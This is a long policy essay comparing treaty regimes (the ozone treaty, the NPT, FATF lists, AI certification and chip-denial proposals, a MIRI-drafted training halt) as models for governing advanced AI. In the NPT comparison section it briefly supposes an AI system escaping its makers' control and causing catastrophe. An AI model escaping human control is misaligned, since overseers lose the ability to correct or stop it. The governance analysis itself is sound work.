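The best statistical evidence comes from Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), which used ratification dates to estimate whether one state's decision to join sped up or delayed the others'. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications caused later ones. That supports the tipping explanation, but it does not show how many states would have joined anyway.

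Other scholars give more weight to the nature of the problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough for some influential states to justify acting alone. It treats the trade bans as a supporting measure to stop companies from moving to outside states and still selling to members. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance*, credit equity, flexibility and accountability.

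Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing CFCs cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. There were few such companies, so a government could bargain directly with its main producers.

The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests. Suppose cheap substitutes halve the cost of joining in the example, from 3 to 1.5. A state is still better off by 0.5 if it stays out, so no state joins because of substitutes alone. But with the trade bans in place, the tipping point falls from 6.5 other states to 5. Substitutes lowered the cost of joining enough for moderate trade bans to be decisive. If the cost had fallen below 1, each state would have made the cuts for its own sake, and the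 bans would have served mainly to limit leakage. Some rich countries may have been in that position.

An AI treaty would start from worse conditions than the ozone treaty did. The closest equivalent to the substitute chemicals would be AI systems known to be safe and almost as useful as the forbidden ones, and the companies that build the most advanced models would have to expect to profit from selling these safe systems.

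### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed using the same approach on climate change. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from all non-members. The tariff would cover goods in general, not only those that cause emissions, so its purpose is clearly to make other countries join. In his simulations, all, some or no countries joined, depending on the levels of the tax and the tariff.

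Barrett and Dannenberg object to his assumption that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club. They think no government would keep such a promise, because a country refrains from tariffs only if others do the same. Retaliation raises the tipping point, or removes it if the gain from free riding is large enough. A club that failed to reach the tipping point could end in a trade war with no benefit to the climate. Barrett (2008) also doubts whether outside states would accept blunt tariffs as legitimate, since someone has to decide what each country should do and how severely to punish it.

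Tariffs that only offset leakage would be easier to defend but hard to calculate, because two identical products from the same country can cause very different emissions depending on how the factory got its electricity. The ozone treaty's members faced the same problem with goods made with an ozone-depleting substance but not containing it, and they were able to leave it unsolved.

Barrett recommends addressing climate change through narrower treaties on particular gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suits it. In 2016 the ozone treaty's members adopted one such agreement, an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced some of the older ones and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019 and will reduce projected production and use of HFCs by more than 80 percent over 30 years, according to the Ozone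 Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. It also provides for bans on trading HFCs with states that do not accept the limits. Like CFCs, HFCs are physical goods that customs officers can test for and industry can replace.

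## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty: states that never joined and one that left

The ozone treaty's trade bans never had to outweigh a military incentive, because making CFCs gave no government military power. States have a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons, which can deter an invasion. Even so, only nine states have them today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five of its members to have them. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

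### The bargain and the inspections

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) took effect on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty until 1992.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and they also hold the five permanent seats on the Security Council. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stockpile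 has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal.

American military protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea a stronger reason to join than the treaty itself did, because it made a bomb of their own less valuable. When South Korea explored building one in the 1970s, the United States called that protection into question, and South Korea ratified the treaty.

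Each member without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, compare the results with the state's records, and leave cameras and seals to reveal any movement between visits. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the kind of uranium that sustains an explosion).

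Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret nuclear programme. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, but it binds only the members that accept it, so a state can belong to the treaty and still refuse the stronger inspections.

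### India and the suppliers' group

India refused to join a treaty that let China keep nuclear weapons and denied them to India. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporters realised that they could arm an outside state by accident, and seven of them began meeting in London the next year. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

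The Nuclear Suppliers Group operates by consensus, without a treaty. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, and each government applies these through its own export law. Since 1992, a buyer other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has normally had to open all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. This puts pressure on outside states without their consent, because they have no right to buy another country's reactors.

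India tested more weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The Security Council condemned both countries, and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which it had lifted by late 2001. The United States came to see India as a counterweight to China, and in 2005 the two countries agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. Under the deal, India would separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing. In September 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors.

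Defenders of the exemption pointed out that it put more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics answered that India had obtained the treaty's main material benefit without giving up its weapons, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium to make more of them. Both points seem right. The exemption improved oversight of one outside state, but it also suggested to others that an important enough country can wait for better terms. Pakistan, with a worse export record and less American support, asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

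### Israel's low price for staying out

Israel built a reactor at Dimona with French help around 1960 and has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons. Outside analysts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. Since 1969 the United States has largely accepted this ambiguity and stopped pressing Israel to join the treaty. The suppliers' rules make it hard for Israel to import power reactors, and it has no nuclear power plants, but staying outside the treaty has had few other consequences for it.

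States outside the treaty have made it harder for its members to agree. Members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Arab states want such a zone largely because of Israel's arsenal.

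### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave.

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two of the treaty's negotiators, examined Article X after the North Korean case. The article lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member itself judges whether the events are serious enough. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons.

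North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, claiming that it had to give only the one day left on its earlier notice. The treaty's members have never collectively decided whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

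The Security Council then imposed sanctions, binding on all UN members, that at first covered arms, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. By the end of 2017, after five more tests, they also banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy but did not reverse its nuclear programme, and outside estimates now put its arsenal at about 50 warheads. Most of its trade goes through China, so the sanctions depended heavily on Chinese enforcement. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures, and in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the expert panel that reported on violations.

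The strongest sanctions on North Korea came after it already had nuclear weapons, when it had the most to lose by giving them up. In 2009 the UN Security Council tried to discourage other states from leaving the treaty. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged exporters to sell nuclear goods only if they could demand them back when a buyer ended its inspections. An AI agreement could attach the same condition to chip exports.

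### A duty on every state

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep terrorists and other private groups from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. It did so after the exposure of a smuggling network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The NPT did not bind Pakistan, which had never joined it, and much of the network operated through companies in countries with weak export laws.

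The resolution bars states from helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires them to pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or transport these weapons, and to control the relevant materials at home through accounting, physical security, border checks and export licences. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution even though these duties bind it too. It could do so because the text placed no limits on its own arsenal or those of the five permanent members.

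An AI version of Resolution 1540 might reach further than the original, because private companies build most of the leading AI models. It could require every state to stop companies on its territory from training a forbidden model. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could exempt a company it favoured by licensing it.

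### Iran: a member under attack

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970, so its case is about compliance rather than membership. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and several rounds of sanctions followed. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme, including a 3.67 percent cap on enrichment (the share of uranium-235 in the uranium).

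The deal also contained a way around the veto. If one of the participating powers complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help to restore them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" to restore the sanctions in September 2025.

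By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that kept all 7 would have to remove 809 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67 percent, 988 to reach 60 percent and 992 to reach 90 percent. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium at 440.9 kilograms. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten times the agency's 25-kilogram benchmark.

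On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the twelve-day campaign. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran blames the attacks for its alleged non-compliance. The attacks may explain why Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, but they don't explain the board's finding, which came before them and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites.

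A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran again. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it. The draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived some American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two sides gave themselves 60 days to settle the nuclear questions, but that Iran still refused to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. In September, the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again.

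On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions. Iran's president said he would accept verification as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and removed his vice-president from the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

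Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) quotes a September bill as saying that membership would "bring nothing but losses". According to the Egyptian outlet Vetogate (2026), a member of parliament's security committee replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. That order would make sense for a state that wanted the bomb, since an early announcement brings penalties before any protection.

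The dispute also prevented consensus at the treaty's 2026 Review Conference in New York. The final draft included a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on this wording, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, announced that the conference had failed to reach consensus, as had the previous two, and called the result "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is more pessimistic about the conference format than about the treaty. He notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and thinks such issues should not be their focus. The treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document,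 so every member remains bound.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The NPT's preamble repeats the ban (United Nations, *Treaty Text*, 2010). The Charter's main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Refusing to join a treaty or breaking one is not an armed attack.

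Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. On the strict reading, the attack must have started. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence would let a state act against an imminent attack. They often cite an exchange between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. In that exchange, the American secretary of state required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A UN panel of senior statesmen accepted anticipatory self-defence in 2004 but rejected preventive force, meaning an attack on a danger that may develop later. It said that a state that fears such a danger should go to the Security Council. The American government had claimed a broader right in 2002, arguing that it could not wait for certainty about weapons of mass destruction.

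The leading precedent is Israel's air strike of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was an NPT member and the IAEA was inspecting the site, while Israel was outside the treaty. Israel argued that Iraq meant to build a bomb and that the strike had to come before the reactor started up, because a later attack would have spread radiation. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It also said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own facilities to inspectors. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel neither provided redress nor opened its facilities.

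Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Some lawyers see this as a sign that the rule is weakening, but it may only show that few states wanted to defend Syria, which itself denied that the building was a reactor.

### Whether strikes delayed the bomb

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and defenders of the Osirak strike give it some of the credit. Historians have been more doubtful. Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005) that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb because it was under French and international oversight. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that before the strike Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a weapon but had not firmly decided to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret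 programme with far more staff and money, based on enrichment, which is easier to hide than a reactor. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor.

The strike on Syria's reactor looks more successful, since there is no public sign that Syria rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help and one main site, and it fell into civil war four years later.

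The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). That must have slowed any attempt to make more enriched uranium. But the existing stock is unaccounted for, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels where it believes Iran stores the uranium. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The strikes may therefore have delayed Iran's nuclear programme while making the length of the delay much harder to estimate.

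The American and Israeli bombing of Iran may have changed how much other governments value membership in the treaty. Iran was a member and had admitted inspectors, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked. This is partly because North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul, but a government weighing its options could still conclude that nuclear weapons would protect it better than the treaty.

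### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced AI resembles nuclear technology most in its supply chain. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and so are advanced AI chips, which depend on a few companies in a few countries. Those countries could form a suppliers' group and sell only to states that opened all their large data centres to inspection, much as nuclear exporters have done since 1992. The group would not need buyers' consent to set this condition. But an influential member could press the others to exempt a friendly state, as one can in the nuclear group.

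The comparison is much weaker for checking compliance. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because each kilogram can be in only one place, and stolen material is missing from where it was. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies elsewhere, and a drive holding the weights is much easier to hide than Iran's uranium.

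In both nuclear technology and AI, civilian and forbidden uses share equipment, but to different degrees. The machines that enrich uranium for power plants can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector can take a sample and measure whether the uranium is enriched to 4 percent or 60 percent. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a forbidden one, and an inspector can't tell which by examining the chips. The amount of material needed for a bomb has stayed fairly stable, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Members would therefore have to revise an AI treaty's limits often, which is awkward when each change needs their consent.

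The most important difference may be how much failure each regime can tolerate. The NPT has survived four nuclear-armed outside states. A new nuclear power makes war more dangerous, but its weapons do harm mainly if its leaders decide to use them, and the threat of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to. Retaliation would not deter an AI system that had escaped its makers' control, and one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. People who expect this would consider an AI treaty with the NPT's record a failure. If governments can keep advanced AI under control and deter one another from misusing it, a few outside states would be dangerous but tolerable, as Pakistan is now, and the NPT would be an encouraging model.

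## A proposed certificate for countries, with markets closed to the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to certify countries whose governments regulate AI properly. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified ones. A government could still stay out, but its companies would lose customers in the certified countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls what outside states can buy, and this proposal would also control what they can sell.

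The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected the serious dangers to appear first in private companies, and thought military arms control would take longer. A country could therefore hold a certificate while its army trained a model that no regulator had inspected.

### How a country would earn the certificate

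The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators, and each country would write them into its own law. In one version, the law would require a licence to develop or deploy a model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences. Running 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, so a data centre just below the chip threshold could still train a model that needs a licence. Licensed data centres would have to account for their chips and turn away unlicensed AI companies.

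The organisation would then check whether the country had passed the law and whether its regulator could enforce it. National officials would inspect the companies. This would keep trade secrets within the country, which partly answers Leicht's point that neither leading power wants to expose its models to foreigners. But the certificate would depend on officials who may want their own country's companies to win. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

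Certified countries would accept AI products only if every country in the AI supply chain had a certificate. They could also stop exporting AI chips and models to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified ones would lose its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to leave punishing rule-breakers to others. Under this condition, punishment would happen by default, and a government that wanted leniency would have to persuade the others to change the rules. But if one very large market left, others might follow, and the scheme could collapse.

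### Audits in aviation and shipping

The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground a plane, but if a country falls short, the American regulator can ban its airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from a country that fails the International Maritime Organization's standards, and other ships that deal with that country's ports risk costly inspections.

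Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. Aviation is also an easy case, because nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization and a plane is of no use in a foreign country unless it can land there.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

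The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a better precedent for dealing with outsiders. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later extended them to terrorist financing. It has 40 members, but together with its regional sister bodies it covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). Its recommendations are not treaty obligations. It checks countries' laws and whether they work, and it publishes two lists of countries that fall short.

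Countries on the grey list have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring. In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from the list and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to Myanmar (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

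Much of the pressure is supposed to come from banks. A London bank that handles payments for a bank in a grey-listed country may check those payments more closely, charge more or end the relationship. No government has to order this, and the listed country need not have agreed to anything.

Many listed countries have changed their laws. By October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the lists, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's figure that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Both sets of figures rely on the FATF's assessment of its own work.

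Researchers disagree about whether the lists cost countries money. In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse found that money from abroad held in a country's banks fell after the country was listed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, pointed out that gaps in the data had reduced her sample from 47 listed countries to 10. The effect disappeared when they included all 47, but they had to drop the statistical controls to do so, which makes their result only a correlation. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

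Later studies did find that listing reduced capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated a large fall. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked for a sudden change in inflows at the date of listing, to separate the effect of the list from the problems that put a country on it. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

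So the lists probably do hurt, mostly in poorer countries that depend on foreign banks, but it is unclear whether they reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure money laundering, and preliminary research in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years later. A certificate for AI could likewise lead to new laws and agencies without making models safer.

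The lists have also had the least effect on the states that resisted most. Iran and North Korea are still on the black list. Russia is not on it, although the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023. The FATF decides by consensus, and an AI organisation that did the same would find it hard to refuse a certificate to a powerful country with allies on its board.

### An exporter without a certificate

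Suppose a company in Velland, an invented country without a certificate, makes ultrasound scanners. Each scanner contains an AI model, trained in Velland, that looks for tumours. The company sells 1,000 scanners a year: 200 at home, 700 in certified countries and 100 elsewhere. Hospitals already require paperwork for medical equipment, so a certified country can easily add a question about where the model was trained. Once certified countries close their markets to the scanners, the company loses 70 percent of its sales and has a strong reason to lobby Velland's government to seek a certificate.

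The scanner company also has a cheaper option, which is to replace the model with one trained in a certified country. The ban would then have protected foreign patients and Velland's AI developers would have lost a customer, but the scanner company would no longer need to lobby anyone. Only the AI industry, which may be small, would still be putting pressure on the government.

The ban fails if the AI is hidden deep in the supply chain. The company might use a Velland model only to design the scanner's plastic casing, or buy a circuit board from a supplier that used one. Nothing in the finished scanner would reveal this. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs and gave up on it. Certified countries could require records from every supplier, as the Forest Stewardship Council does to keep certified timber separate from other wood. But these records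 would be easier to falsify than timber records, because timber has to come from a forest and a supplier can run a copied model on an office computer without recording it.

A large home market also weakens the ban. If Velland were big enough to buy 850 of the 1,000 scanners, with 150 going to certified countries, the company would lose only 15 percent of its sales. The United States and China both have large home markets. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to refuse products containing American models, and few could do without them.

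Online services don't pass through customs either. A hospital abroad could send its images to a server in Velland and get a diagnosis back. Its government could forbid this, and a licensed hospital would probably obey. Private users are harder to stop, especially if they pay through a third country or if the company publishes the model's weights. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

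Even a watertight ban would only cost Velland's developers their foreign customers, and they could still train a dangerous model.

### Whether world trade law allows it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not treat one member's product worse than the same product from another. A ban on goods from uncertified countries would break this rule unless an exception applied. The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, if they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

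Trager and colleagues think that bans based on international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks of AI. That seems right for a ban on frontier models, but it is less clear for the scanner, whose model endangers nobody outside the hospital. Refusing the scanner would mainly be a way to pressure Velland's government over other companies' models.

The nearest precedent is a dispute over shrimp. The United States refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against the method. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country had no certificate. It then made the scheme more flexible, negotiated more seriously with the affected countries, and won in 2001.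 By that reasoning, a ban on AI from uncertified countries would be easier to defend legally if careful companies there could qualify on their own. But those companies would then have less reason to press their governments to join.

The security exception is broader and lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States argues that each state judges this for itself, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges can check whether a war or other emergency in international relations exists. A feared AI accident in peacetime might not count as one. The exception also covers duties under the UN Charter, so a Security Council decision would settle the matter, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

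A government that loses such a case can stall by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019. Retaliation by trading partners is probably a bigger deterrent than a ruling.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed an agreement that would rely more on withholding supplies from outside states than on closing markets to them. The United States and its democratic allies would lead it, and most states willing to follow its rules could join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, and would share its benefits, especially with poorer members. They would also keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models from outside states. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and would then lose access as well.

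The leverage comes from the concentration of the chip industry. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print advanced chips. Denying Velland chips makes the dangerous model harder to build, whereas an import ban only makes it less profitable. Denying chips also works against a country with a large home market and against an army, which has no exports to lose.

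Members could receive subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing power, help building their own industries, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help choose the benefits, since China may offer aid with fewer conditions. But a state could leave with the chips and weights it had received, much as North Korea kept its reactor. Access to a model that runs on another member's computers is a safer reward, because that member can switch it off.

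O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows how to verify such an agreement at an acceptable cost, and that states may be lenient with their national champions. He also leaves open whether China should be a member. He writes that if China built a chip industry that needed nothing from the allies, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

### A club, its authors and its rivals

Critics of certification can point to the FATF, which a few rich countries founded and whose lists hurt developing countries most. Trager and colleagues would give non-frontier states seats on the board and provide technical help and inspections to countries that cannot afford their own. The FATF moved in the same direction in June 2026, when it launched a group in which the heads of its regional bodies advise on strategy, and Jamaica and Nigeria took part in its meeting as guests in their own right. But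 this came 37 years after the FATF was founded, and guests do not vote. An AI organisation that wanted poorer countries to trust it would have to give them a say while it was still writing the standards.

Incumbent companies might also write standards that suit themselves. They know the most about frontier models and can afford licences that a newcomer cannot. Two of the proposal's co-authors worked at Microsoft. The proposal would include independent experts and civil society on the board, and its thresholds would spare most small developers. These measures would make the system fairer, but regulators would still depend on the companies for much of their information.

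The hardest problem is a rival bloc: China could certify its own partners, perhaps through WAICO, and each bloc could close its market to the other. A club of only half the world's states would be below the tipping point in the ozone treaty's ten-state example, so its trade bans would push members out. Trager and colleagues accept that a club of allies would have less legitimacy elsewhere, but think it could start quickly and expand, or apply stricter rules alongside a looser global standard. A club that started small should delay its trade bans until it included most of the world's market.

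### What governments have built since 2023

No organisation certifies countries for AI safety. The closest thing to a condition on market access is the EU's AI Act, which applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. Its requirements apply to the company and its product, so a careful developer can still sell there even if its own country neglects AI safety.

The United States has sorted countries more by their relations with Washington than by how they regulate AI. In January 2025 it issued a rule that gave close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, gave arms-embargoed countries none, and placed a large group of countries in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Its own grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January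 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The two governments have no diplomatic relations, so the fact that both signed suggests that access to American technology is a strong inducement, though Washington has not asked for safety rules in return.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the two proposals, arguing that only states whose regulation an international agency has certified should be able to import advanced chips. The plan keeps the audit but avoids the unworkable task of tracing AI through every product. It would need the consent of the few governments that control chip exports, above all the United States.

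## A proposed halt led by the United States and China

The certification plans would let companies keep building more capable AI, provided their governments regulated them well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants every country to stop instead. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and as a last resort its members could bomb data centres in a state that had never joined. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues republished the paper without the articles but with the same limits.

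The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably act as their makers intend) and governments have strong controls on misuse.

### Limits on training, chips and research

Under Article I, a member may not develop superintelligence and must stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so Article IV limits the computation used in training instead. Developers may freely train models with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report their code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Article IV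 bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the agreement's technical body may allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The proposed halt would stop frontier development. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit on training compute. People could keep using those models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

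Article V requires members to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored sites within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller, unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners.

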